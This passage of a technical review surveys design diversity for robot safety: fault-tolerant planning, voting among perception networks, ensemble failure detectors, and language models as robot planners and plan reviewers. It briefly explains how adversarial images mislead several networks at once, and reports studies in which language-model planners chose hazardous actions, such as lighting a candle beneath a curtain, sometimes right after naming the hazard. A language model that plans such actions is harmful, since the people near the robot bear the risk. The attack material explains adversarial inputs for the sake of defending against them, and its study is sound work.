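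The limit *n* keeps the problem manageable. If each of a plan's 20 actions can succeed or fail, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of successes and failures, but only 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 if at most two actions may fail. A real planner must also consider the different things the robot may do after a failure, but the limit reduces its work for the same reason. Pineda, Lu and colleagues found in *Fault-Tolerant Planning under Uncertainty* that allowing for errors greatly increases the number of situations a robot can reach and considerably degrades the performance of standard planning algorithms. They also plan for a limited number of faults, using an error model that gives the likelihood of each kind.

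The LAAS group would call much of this robustness. The domain model has to describe both what each action normally does and how it can go wrong, so the planner depends on a correct model even more than an ordinary planner does. A mistake in the model also breaks the assumption that failures are rare. If the model's driving times are half the real ones, every drive will take longer than planned. A plan that tolerates two late arrivals will fail on the third drive, and raising *n* to three would only delay the failure until the fourth.

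The two approaches could work together. If a plan tolerated a slipping wheel, FTplan would switch planners less often, and a switch would then be better evidence that the model was wrong.

### Planning with a model known to be imperfect

Other researchers accept that the domain model may be wrong but do not write a second one. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* lets designers mark the parts of a single model that they are unsure of. If *m* details are uncertain, each either true or false, there are 2*ᵐ* possible complete models. The planner looks for one plan that works under a large enough share of them.

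The extra safety makes the plans longer. In one delivery problem in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011), with *m* = 5 and therefore 32 possible models, the plan had 48 actions when the required robustness was 0.3 and 66 when it was 0.4. The additional actions used loading robots from different manufacturers. Retrying with the same robot did not improve the chance of success, because every attempt fails if the model is wrong about what that robot can do. However, the method only covers uncertainties that the designers have thought of, because a detail that nobody marked as uncertain is the same in all 32 models.

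*Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (2020) is closer to FTplan because the robot changes models during the mission. The designers arrange several domain models in tiers. A model in a higher tier allows fewer possible effects for each action, so it is more optimistic and supports more ambitious goals. After each action, the system checks whether the current model allows the observed result. If it doesn't, the system moves down to a tier whose model does and usually adopts a more modest goal.

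For a rover, the top model might assume that every drive reaches its destination, with the goal of photographing all five rocks. The middle model might allow for drives that stop short, with the goal of photographing three. The lowest might allow for a jammed wheel, with the goal of returning to the starting point. If a drive stops short, the system switches from the top model to the middle one.

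FTplan waits until a plan has failed, then switches models without diagnosing the cause. The tiered system checks the model's predictions after every action, so it may detect a wrong model while more of the mission can still be saved. But its models are not independent descriptions of the same world, because each lower model permits everything the one above it permits, and more. A lower tier helps only if its designers foresaw the kind of problem the robot meets. For example, if no tier allows for soft sand, the robot has no model that explains why it is stuck.

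*Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that keeps a single inaccurate model and adapts the robot's planning during execution. For example, if drives across a certain patch of ground keep ending in the wrong place, the robot can plan routes around the patch without knowing the cause. This could cope with an omission that two separately written models share, because the evidence comes from the robot's own experience. The robot must survive that experience, however, so the method is better suited to problems like wheel slip than to hazards like cliffs.

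Developers can also look for faults before the robot sets out by verifying its domain model. A verification tool searches the model for a sequence of actions that violates a safety property, but it may return sequences that no planner would produce, because they do not lead to the goal. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) therefore proposes searching only for unsafe sequences that also reach the goal. Developers can do this with either a model checker, which explores the possible states systematically, or a planner instructed to find an unsafe plan.

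Verification can find a mistake in a single model before the mistake causes a failure. But the developers must first state the safety property, and the tool assumes that the model describes each action correctly. If the model gives a driving time of 15 seconds, the tool uses that figure even if it is wrong. *Fault tolerant planning* argues that neither formal verification nor intensive testing can guarantee the removal of every fault, and proposes diverse models as an additional protection.

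LAAS now works on verification and testing. LAAS-CNRS's *Critical autonomous systems* describes research on translating robot programming languages into formal ones, so that engineers can verify properties of a model and generate code that checks them while the robot runs. It also covers testing in simulation, where the main difficulty is recreating sufficiently complex environments and situations. The run-time checks could supply part of what the FTplan prototype lacked, if engineers write some of them to examine a plan before the robot acts on it.

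## Experiments with diverse learned perception

The LAAS experiment could not measure how often two separately written planning models fail together. Joint failures are easier to measure for perception models, which identify objects and signs in camera images and other sensor readings. People can label a set of images with the right answers, which serve the same purpose as Knight and Leveson's gold program, and every version can process the same images.

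The experiments test whether a system survives when a hardware fault or an attacker corrupts one of its models, and whether uncorrupted models make different mistakes. Papers often address both questions. Only diversity helps against the mistakes of uncorrupted models, but identical spare copies may be enough against random corruption, as they are against physical faults in conventional computers. An attacker who knows one weakness, however, could corrupt all the copies.

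### Ways to make perception models differ

The simplest way to get a second version of a network is to train it again from different random weights. Both versions learn from the same images, so they will probably differ mainly on borderline cases. Neither will recognise a type of obstacle that is missing from those images.

A network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, affects which patterns it learns easily. A convolutional network starts by combining neighbouring pixels, while a vision transformer can compare distant parts of an image from its first layer. Architecture also affects how much accuracy a network loses when an image is corrupted. In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) tested single networks on photographs overlaid with lines. The accuracy of ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network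 with 83 million weights, fell from 83 to 52 per cent. Swin-tiny, a transformer a third of that size, fell from 81 to 55 per cent.

Different training data can expose one version to situations that are missing from another's training. But Machida, in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, points out that developers normally use all their data to train the best single model they can. Splitting the data between two versions would make each weaker, and collecting a second dataset costs money and may leave the same gaps as the first.

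Developers can also keep one network and alter its input, much as data diversity does for conventional programs. Machida gave a network 10,000 handwritten digits, then the same digits shifted by two pixels, rotated by 20 degrees or overlaid with noise. The network misread 109 of the originals, but it misread only 43 digits in all four forms. The method needs few extra resources, and developers can add it to a robot already in use. However, the network misread 691 of the rotated digits, so the adjudicator would have many more wrong answers to reject. When Machida repeated the test with traffic signs, the network read all four forms correctly for only 29 per cent of stop signs.

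A different type of sensor changes the physical measurement, so it can reveal things that no network could find in a camera image. It is also the most expensive of these options.

### One corrupted model in a simulated car

In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (DSN 2025), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues put three object detectors in a car in the CARLA driving simulator. All three were different sizes of the same detector, YOLOv5. A voter accepted a result if at least two of them agreed.

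During each run of about 30 seconds, the researchers corrupted the detectors one after another by randomly changing their weights. On average, 8 seconds passed before a detector was corrupted, and corrupted detectors later stopped working altogether. In half the runs, the system also restarted one detector every 3 seconds, which took half a second and restored its original weights.

With restarts, the car had no collisions in 40 runs on eight routes, compared with collisions in 33 of 40 runs without them. On one route, the researchers also varied the time between restarts, with five runs at each interval. The car had collisions in none of the runs at 3 seconds, one at 5 seconds, two at 7 seconds and three at 9 seconds.

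This is evidence of safer driving, not just of fewer perception errors, although the 40 runs total only about 20 minutes in a simulator. The faults were also far more frequent than anyone would expect on the road. Wen and colleagues assume in their reliability calculations for traffic signs that a model stays healthy for 1,523 seconds on average.

The result is stronger evidence for restarts than for diversity. The driving trials tested neither one detector with restarts nor three identical detectors. In the traffic-sign calculations, one network with restarts had a reliability of 0.920, three networks without restarts had 0.903, and three with restarts had 0.953. Recovery is easy here because the system only has to load a correct copy of the weights. A restart can't fix a mistake the network learned in training, because the saved weights contain the same mistake.

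Some of the same researchers had run simpler trials a year earlier. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues drove one short route ten times with each combination of healthy and corrupted detectors, without restarting any detectors. A car whose only detector was corrupted collided in nine of the ten runs. A car with one healthy and one corrupted detector collided in six or seven, depending on which detectors it had, and a car with two healthy detectors and one corrupted one collided in none.

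The pair of detectors did badly because the voter produced no output when they disagreed. The car then kept its speed and steering, although it was already close behind another vehicle. Yet the 2025 reliability calculations give two versions a higher reliability than three (0.967 against 0.953, with restarts) because they do not count a withheld output as an error. Such a measure can therefore favour a design that drives worse. Braking on disagreement might have prevented many of the collisions but caused unnecessary stops.

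In the earlier trials, no car with only healthy detectors crashed, even with a single detector, so diversity could not have reduced crashes among those cars. Neither paper considers the extra computation needed to run several detectors. The fair comparison would be three copies of the best detector, which would probably tolerate a random fault in one copy as well as diverse detectors do. A single larger detector would be a poor comparison because one fault could still corrupt it.

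### Healthy detectors that miss the same objects

Shared errors are harder to count in object detection than in classification, because one image can contain many objects. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) gives the example of an image with a person, a bicycle and a dog. One version finds the person and the bicycle, and the other finds only the person. If a version must get the whole image right, both have failed. Counting by object shows that both found the person, only one found the bicycle, and both missed the dog.

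They therefore define two measures. For each image, let *O* be the set of all real objects together with all the nonexistent objects that any version reports, and let *Eᵢ* be the part of *O* that version *i* gets wrong. Then

coverage = average of 1 − |*E₁* ∩ … ∩ *Eₙ*| / |*O*|,

certainty = average of 1 − |*E₁* ∪ … ∪ *Eₙ*| / |*O*|.

Coverage is the share of objects that at least one version gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. In the example they are 2/3 and 1/3. A perfect adjudicator's accuracy would equal the coverage, and the accuracy of any adjudicator that keeps unanimous answers is at least the certainty.

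Nagao and Machida tested every pair and trio of seven detectors on 2,000 images from a simulated drive. YOLOv8n alone got 81 per cent of objects right. Adding YOLOv11n, from the same family, raised coverage to 85 per cent, while adding FCOS, which has a different architecture, raised it to 92 per cent. The best trio reached 95 per cent.

These figures are probably too high for the more diverse groups. Suppose an image contains four objects and two versions both miss the same one, so coverage is 3/4. If the second version also reports four objects that do not exist, *O* grows to eight. The first version is right about the four new entries because it did not report them, so coverage rises to 7/8 even though both versions still miss the same real object. For a robot that must not hit anything, a separate count of the real objects that every version missed would be more useful.

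High coverage did not lead to good results after voting either. Nagao and Machida scored the combined output by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed objects and false reports. RetinaNet, the best of the five detectors they scored individually, reached 0.588. When two of three detectors had to agree, the best of the 35 groups reached 0.571. The group with the highest coverage scored 0.557, less than one of its members, FCOS, scored alone.

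A looser rule helped slightly. When any one detector's report was enough, one group of three reached 0.593. Four detectors scored 0.609 when two votes were enough. Adding a fifth detector raised the requirement to three votes, and the score dropped to 0.559, though the fifth was also the weakest.

Extra cameras did worse than extra detectors. With YOLOv8n on five cameras instead of one, coverage rose to 90 per cent, but the score after voting fell from 0.522 to 0.374. The spacing of the cameras may explain part of this. The additional cameras were 30 or 60 centimetres to the side of the first, so they saw nearby objects in different places relative to the background. If a pedestrian is 50 centimetres wide, the boxes from two cameras 30 centimetres apart overlap by 20 centimetres out of a combined 80, or 25 per cent, but the test required 50 per cent. Unless the system corrects for the cameras'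 positions, it will treat two correct detections as different objects.

The study measured only perception, not driving. It also did not compare the groups with a single larger detector that uses as much computing as all of a group's members combined.

### Healthy classifiers that misread the same images

In classification, each image has one correct label, so the overlap is easier to interpret. For their 2025 paper, Wen and colleagues trained three networks, AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet, on photographs of German traffic signs and tested them on 12,630 others. Each network misread between 4 and 8 per cent of them. On average across pairs, 44 per cent of the less accurate network's errors were on images that the other network also misread. If the networks had failed independently, the figure would have been about 5 per cent.

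Machida's 2019 experiment gives enough detail to work out how diversity affects a vote. He trained three different algorithms on the same images: a convolutional network, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible gap. He also trained three neural networks with different architectures. The table gives the number of test images each version misread, out of 10,000 digits and 2,520 traffic signs. The vote figures are calculated from his counts and assume that a vote fails whenever at least two versions are wrong.

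| Versions and task | Average version | Best version | Vote of three | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three algorithms, digits | 233 | 109 | 193 | 66 |
| Three networks, digits | 118 | 89 | 90 | 29 |
| Three algorithms, signs | 266 | 130 | 230 | 86 |
| Three networks, signs | 178 | 130 | 149 | 64 |

If the three algorithms had failed independently on the digits, the vote would have misclassified about 15 images instead of 193, and all three would almost never have been wrong at once. The algorithms work in very different ways, but they were trained on the same images, and some digits are hard to read.

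The vote beat the average version in all four cases but never beat the best one. Machida suggests that voting is still worth considering when developers don't know which model will do best in a new environment. Voting gave similar protection against an unlucky choice of version in the Knight–Leveson data, but there it made failures 19 times rarer than for an average version, whereas here it reduced them by 14 to 24 per cent.

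### Better ways to combine the answers

A majority vote counts every network equally, however confident it is. Most classifiers give a score to every possible label, so the adjudicator can add up the scores instead, which is called soft voting. One confident network can then outweigh two with low confidence.

Rosales and colleagues compared majority voting with score averaging on ordinary photographs, using all 364 possible groups of three from 14 networks. With majority voting, the vast majority of groups were less accurate than their best member. Averaging the scores did better. Groups whose members disagreed more often tended to gain less, which is not surprising, since a network that disagrees with the others may be wrong.

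For traffic signs, Gao and colleagues reported a small gain from soft voting with their risk-based weights. On 6,315 images, the best single network, EfficientNetB0, was correct 98.13 per cent of the time, a majority vote was correct 97.88 per cent of the time, and the weighted soft vote was correct 98.40 per cent of the time. Compared with EfficientNetB0, the weighted soft vote misread about 17 fewer images and reduced the most dangerous misreadings from 17 to 11. When the researchers divided their test images differently, it reduced them only from 16 to 14. With numbers this small, chance could account for much of the difference.

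The two extra networks, AlexNet and VGG16, have about 200 million weights between them, while EfficientNetB0 in its usual form has about 5 million. Gao and colleagues did not test whether a larger version of EfficientNet would have achieved the same gain with fewer weights. They also did not use the images to steer a car, so the result concerns perception errors, not driving.

Rosales and colleagues likewise compared each group with its best member, not with a single network of the group's total size. Three copies of ResNet50 have about 77 million weights, slightly fewer than one ResNeXt-101. In the paper's tests of single networks, ResNeXt-101 was more accurate than ResNet50 by 7 percentage points on ordinary photographs and by 17 points on photographs overlaid with lines. An ensemble of three ResNet50s would have to improve on one ResNet50 by as much to match a single network of similar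 size.

Developers can also enforce diversity by training the networks together. Negative correlation learning penalises networks for making similar predictions. Rosales and colleagues found that ensembles handled corrupted images better when the training balanced the accuracy of each network against that of the whole ensemble. Conventional N-version programming isolates its teams to keep their mistakes from coinciding, whereas joint training can discourage coinciding mistakes directly, at least for the kinds that occur in the training images.

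### Images made to mislead

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network produces the wrong output. The attacker works out how each pixel affects the output and changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the error. Attacks made for one network often work on another that the attacker has never seen.

Training explains much of this, because networks that learn the same task from similar images come to rely on similar patterns, including faint ones that people overlook. An alteration that hides such a pattern can mislead every network that relies on it. The networks do not have to be very similar for this to happen, because many tiny effects add up.

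Suppose each network multiplies every pixel value by a weight of either +*w* or −*w* and adds up the results. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the attacker changes each by 0.03 in the worst direction for the first network, its total shifts by 0.03 × 3,072 × *w*, or about 92*w*. If the second network's weights have the same sign as the first's for only 60 per cent of the values, the other 40 per cent of the changes work against the attack, but the second network's total still shifts by a fifth as much, about 18*w*. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by less than 2*w*. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why a modest similarity can be enough for an attack on one network to affect another.

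In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the attacker replaces the operational profile by choosing images for their difficulty, so the robot meets hard images more often than in normal use. A low rate of coincident failure in normal use is therefore weak evidence of how diverse versions will perform under attack.

Gao and colleagues tested their three traffic-sign networks with two attacks. The first altered each image in a single step and lowered the networks' accuracy by only one or two percentage points. The second took ten smaller steps and was much more damaging. Under the second attack, single networks classified 47 to 57 per cent of images correctly and the voting systems about 61 or 62 per cent, so voting seems to have added at least four points.

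Part of that gain may come from how they ran the comparison. One of their methods is a weighted vote on labels, in which EfficientNetB0 had more weight than the other two networks combined, so its label always won. On the unaltered images, tested before the attacks, the vote's results were identical to EfficientNetB0's. Under the ten-step attack, however, the vote was right on 60.7 per cent of images and EfficientNetB0 alone on 55.5 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the two were tested on different altered images.

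The images for the voting systems may instead have targeted AlexNet, whose score is the same in both comparisons. In that case, EfficientNetB0 lost about 37 percentage points to images made for a different network, and the best voting system scored less than two points higher than EfficientNetB0. This would be strong evidence that attacks transfer between networks, but little evidence that voting stops them. A more demanding test would let the attacker target all three networks at once, as a determined attacker presumably would.

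### When camera and lidar fail together

Several networks that share a camera cannot recover what the camera failed to record. In the 2024 driving trials, Wen and colleagues assumed that the sensors produce correct data and gave every detector the same input, so the trials could not show whether voting helps when a lens is dirty. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, avoids some of the camera's problems. It works in the dark and detects a wall even if a road is painted on it.

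Cameras and lidar share some weaknesses because both rely on light, which fog, spray and heavy snow scatter. Both can also miss a glass door, since the camera image may show mainly what is behind the glass. Radar uses much longer waves that penetrate fog well, so it may add more diversity than a second light-based sensor, although it shows less detail.

The sensors can also share faults inside the vehicle, such as a loose mounting, a failed power supply or a wrong clock. Some of these faults leave each sensor working but spoil the comparison between them. If the camera and lidar are misaligned by one degree, their positions for an object 50 metres away will differ by almost 0.9 metres. If one sensor's readings arrive 50 milliseconds late, an object approaching at 20 metres per second will appear a metre from where it should be. The adjudicator may then treat one pedestrian as two, or reject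 both reports because they do not match. Adding a third detection network would not help, since the error is in the information used to match the sensors' readings.

An attacker can exploit the fact that a camera and a lidar both respond to a solid object's shape, which determines its outline in the image and where the laser pulses return from. A printed sticker may mislead the camera, but it barely changes the shape that the lidar measures. Sensor diversity makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to find one shape that misleads two networks, but it does not rule the attack out.

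Training can also undo some of the diversity. People find camera images easier to read than lidar data, so it is convenient to label objects in the images and transfer the labels to the lidar data. If the labellers overlook pedestrians in deep shadow, the lidar network will learn to treat them as background, even though the laser measured them well.

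## Experiments with diverse learned policies and language-model planners

A robot can identify everything around it correctly and still do the wrong thing. Many robots steer or move an arm using a learned policy, a network trained to turn sensor readings into commands. In some robots, a language model writes the plan. Researchers can label an image with the right answer, but they can seldom list the right command for every situation. Steering within a lane is one exception.

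### Averaging three steering networks

In *Model Fusion* (2018), Wu, Rubaiyat and colleagues combined three networks that predict a steering angle from road images. Different developers had designed the networks, with different internal structures, for a self-driving car project run by Udacity, an online education company. The researchers added simulated rain, fog and snow to the test images, changed their brightness and contrast, and compared the predicted angles with recorded ones.

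Their voter compares the three angles in pairs and drops any angle that is too far from both of the others. It then averages the remaining angles, giving more weight to networks that made smaller errors on earlier data. Suppose the networks' usual errors are 2, 2 and 4 degrees, and they output 5, 6 and 20 degrees. Dropping the third angle changes the weighted average from 8.4 to 5.5 degrees.

The voter's error was on average 40 per cent lower than the average error of the three networks. Much of this gain probably came from discarding bad steering angles, since one network, Chauffeur, struggled in snow and another, Rambo, in fog. Wu and colleagues report that the voter also beat the third network, Autumn, which did well throughout and was therefore harder to beat than the average. They call their results preliminary. The images were recorded, so a wrong angle never changed what the networks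 saw next. In a moving car, each steering error shifts the view slightly, and errors can build up.

Averaging suits this task because the acceptable angles within a lane form one unbroken range. If 4 and 6 degrees both keep the car in its lane, so does 5. The robot facing a crate in a corridor has two acceptable ranges, one on each side of the crate, and averaging an angle from each can steer it into the crate. A single network can make the same mistake without a voter. If half of its training examples pass the crate on the left and half on the right, and training minimises the squared error, the network will learn to drive straight ahead.

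### Disagreement as a warning

Diverse networks can also help a robot detect trouble rather than mask it, even if the robot doesn't combine their outputs. Developers can train an ensemble, a group of networks that do the same task, from different random weights on the same data. The members learn much the same thing where data are plentiful, but tend to diverge where data are scarce because their outputs there depend more on the starting weights. The robot can treat a large disagreement as a sign of an unfamiliar situation and slow down, stop or ask for help, without needing to know which member is right.

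The members can be policies or dynamics models, which predict what will happen if the robot takes a given action. Policies, like planners, can disagree even in a familiar corridor, which would raise a false alarm. Predictions are easier to compare because only one outcome will occur. Outcomes can still be random, since a stack of blocks may fall either way, so the detector has to separate disagreement between models from this randomness.

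Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, do this by having each member predict a spread of likely outcomes. They then calculate

*u* = *H*(pooled prediction) − average *H*(single prediction),

where *H*, a form of entropy, measures how spread out a prediction is. If two members both expect a block to stop at 10 centimetres, give or take 3, pooling their predictions makes no difference and *u* is zero. If one expects 5 centimetres and the other 15, each give or take 1, the pooled prediction is much wider than either and *u* is large.

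The researchers used recordings held back from training to set the alarm threshold so that most familiar situations stay below it. A safety filter then treats unfamiliar situations as failures to avoid. The filter works like Simplex, except that the fallback controller and the set of safe states are learned.

In a simulated car whose training data never included the dangerous area, the filter raised false alarms in 7 per cent of safe states and missed 5 per cent of unsafe ones. Raising the filter's threshold by 0.3 cut false alarms to 2 per cent but increased misses to 57 per cent. Lowering it by the same amount increased false alarms to 15 per cent and cut misses to 4 per cent.

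In a harder test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives the results over 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total variation between predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |

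The filter that used disagreement halved the failures, but one run in five still failed. The filter in the last row, which did not separate disagreement from chance, prevented slightly more failures, but mostly by keeping the arm from finishing. Seo and colleagues also tried their method on a real arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower, and fewer toppled it with the filter.

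The statistical guarantee behind the threshold limits only false alarms in familiar situations. It does not limit missed failures, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar situations. Seo and colleagues also warn that predictions can be biased in situations that count as familiar. All members may then be confidently wrong together, and *u* stays low.

Sharing components makes the members of an ensemble more likely to make the same mistake. Every member of the ensemble here gets its input from the same encoder, a network that compresses the camera images. If the encoder discards the sheen of a wet floor, all the members will predict normal braking.

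Other detectors look for unusual behaviour without comparing several predictions. The method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) learns only from successful runs. It reduces a policy's inputs and outputs to a few signals and raises an alarm when they depart from the usual pattern. *RAFAIL* (2026) points out that such alarms respond to deviation rather than failure. They can go off after a harmless change in the scene and miss a small but serious error.

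Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, instead trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to recognise failures, using examples they made by altering successful runs. Adding this detector to a robot policy based on a language model raised task success in simulation and on real robots. Because the detector has a different job and different training data, it may well make mistakes in different situations from the policy, but it has learned only the kinds of failure that its developers generated.

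### Language models as planners

A language model can plan without a hand-written domain model. It receives the task in words, perhaps with an image, and returns a list of actions. This removes the risk that a person leaves a constraint out of the domain model, but the plan may still fail to account for one.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports a test of 23 models in which a program checked each plan against fixed danger conditions. The best planner failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4 per cent of tasks but produced dangerous plans on 28.3 per cent. An acceptance test that checks only whether a plan can be carried out would therefore accept most of the dangerous plans.

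In *VerifyLLM* (2025), five smaller models with up to 3 billion weights typically left out 10 or 11 necessary actions per plan, including safety checks. All five made the same kinds of error, but they may not have left out the same actions.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six recent models the same eleven tasks, each with a harmless instruction and a hazard in the scene. One task was to light a candle a few centimetres below a cotton curtain. The paper tested the models on each task in six settings, ranging from chatting about an imagined robot to controlling a simulated arm. Across all models, the share of episodes with a hazardous action rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent in the simulator.

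The increase came from the three models whose weights are public. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2 to 80 per cent, Kimi K3 from 12 to 80 and Qwen3.8-27B from 42 to 90. Two GPT models stayed at or below 10 per cent in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 per cent.

If a robot took a majority vote among the three public models, and they failed independently at their simulator rates, it would choose the hazardous action 93 per cent of the time, which is worse than any one of the models alone. If the robot acted only when all three agreed, it would still take the hazardous action 58 per cent of the time, and more often if the models tended to fail on the same tasks.

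When the six models saw the candle scene as an image and said what to do, 57 of their 60 answers were unsafe, so hardly any vote among them could have given a safe result. The scoring of this task is partly in dispute, because Alt checked 50 of the automated judge's verdicts by hand and disagreed with two, both on candle answers that the judge had called unsafe. Alt also notes that the curtain's height is easier to make out in some formats than in others. Only 14 of 60 candle episodes were unsafe when the models controlled the robot through text, so the image may have caused the mistake the models shared.

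In 55 per cent of the unsafe episodes in which a model controlled the robot step by step, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead, so failure to notice hazards explains only part of the problem. A monitor that stopped the robot at any such warning might catch about half of these episodes without a second model, but it would also stop the robot whenever a model mentioned a danger it was about to avoid.

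### How often language models make the same mistakes

Most measurements of shared errors come from questions with known answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers, on judging which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. When one judge was wrong, another was also wrong about 60 per cent of the time, 7.7 times the rate of about 8 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

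Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of independent judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With *n* = 3 and ρ = 0.56, the three judges provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the average judge, at 92 per cent. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the average judge was right 71 per cent of the time and the majority vote 68 per cent.

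Older and smaller public models shared few errors with the leading ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five of them to a panel of six leading models, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 and the vote's accuracy rose from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, but the three leading models alone reached 93.3 per cent. As with the camera and radar versions, an additional version can make different errors from the others and still be too weak to be the best choice.

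*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice would give 33 per cent. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures.

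Models that give the same wrong answer can outvote those that give the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, the score a perfect adjudicator would have achieved.

Estimates of the overlap vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though events that surprise all forecasters raise these correlations. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90.

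The developer's name is therefore a poor guide to diversity. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a direct test with small public models. Choosing a reviewer from a different model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the judge it was meant to replace. Replacing the judge helped most when the two models' errors differed most, which happened when one model was reluctant to decide and the other was decisive. This result is based on only six arrangements.

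Voting can still help when programs share errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found many joint failures among programs written by coding agents, but votes among three programs failed about a third as often as single programs.

None of these correlations was measured in robot planning, and Alt's results are a reason not to assume they hold there. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was about as safe as the GPT models in chat, but far less safe when controlling a robot arm. Developers would have to measure the overlap in the setting where the robot will use the models.

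### Language models as plan reviewers

*Vote-Tree-Planner* (2025) uses voting inside a language-model planner to decide the order of actions, and reports more accurate and reliable plans. If all the votes come from one model, they share its weaknesses. Voting between models from different developers has the old problem that good plans can differ. It is simpler to have one model propose a plan and others accept or reject it.

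Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, tested models from four developers as reviewers. The models looked for unnecessary, contradictory and missing actions in 100 household episodes recorded by people. In a single pass they found 68 to 80 per cent of the errors, and 85 to 100 per cent of their objections were correct. The o4-mini model found the most errors, while DeepSeek-R1 found the fewest but raised no false objections.

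The researchers scored each reviewer alone or with a planner that revised the actions, but did not score the four as a panel. All four would have missed only 0.4 per cent of errors if they had missed them independently, and 20 per cent if the others had missed everything that o4-mini missed. The reviewers shared some blind spots, such as not flagging objects that were picked up long before they were needed, so the true figure is probably well above 0.4 per cent. Most of the errors affected efficiency and order rather than safety. No published trial seems to have measured how often models from different developers approve the same dangerous robot plan.

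False alarms would limit such a panel. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) compares several ways to screen commands. Language-model reviewers approved no unsafe commands but blocked so many safe ones that they were impractical, while fixed-constraint reviewers approved 26 to 39 per cent of the unsafe commands. If any member could block a command, the panel would block at least as many safe commands as its strictest member.

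The reviewer can also be a different type of model. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a vision-language model proposes three plans for a robot and a learned world model predicts their results. The world model ranked the correct plan first in 96.5 per cent of held-out cases. But if no plan passes after two rounds of replanning, the robot carries out an unverified plan, so detecting a bad plan helps only if replanning produces a better one. This may be tolerable in a laboratory, but a robot near people would need a safe alternative, such as stopping.

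### Different models with the same evidence

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose applying a method from distributed computing to groups of AI models. A Byzantine fault can make a component do anything, including sending different answers to different partners. Tolerating *f* such components takes 3*f* + 1 in total, so four models could tolerate one faulty one. This is a proposal without experiments. Its guarantee fails if one mistake affects more than *f* models, and deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that all of them may make the same mistake when they meet a new type of obstacle.

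One of their own examples is a self-driving car in which four modules classify an object as a plastic bag and a fifth classifies it as a person. The car follows the majority and drives on. This is right if the four are correct, but if they share a camera that cannot distinguish a bag from a person and the fifth has a better sensor, the vote overrides the only useful warning.

He and Yu (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* that reviewers who depend on the same source form a single "fault domain", however different their models are. They count the smallest number of faults that can reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If approval takes three votes out of five and three reviewers read the same outdated measurement, that number is one. Adding reviewers cannot raise it if three votes are still enough, because the original three can still approve the action.

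The evidence from He and Yu is a mathematical argument and a simulation of reviewers; they did not measure real models. In the simulation, when one source was faulty and two of three votes were enough to approve an action, three copies of one model sharing a source approved 97.3 per cent of unsafe actions. Three different models sharing a source approved 96.8 per cent, and three copies of one model with separate sources approved 6.7 per cent.

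These figures follow largely from the simulation's assumptions. Each simulated reviewer that read the faulty source had a set probability of being misled, and the comparison left out faults that copies of the same model would share. The measured correlations between language models suggest that three copies of a real model would do worse than 6.7 per cent, even with separate sources. He and Yu specify 120 tasks for testing real models, but leave the testing to later work. The tasks concern cloud computing and company policy, not robots.

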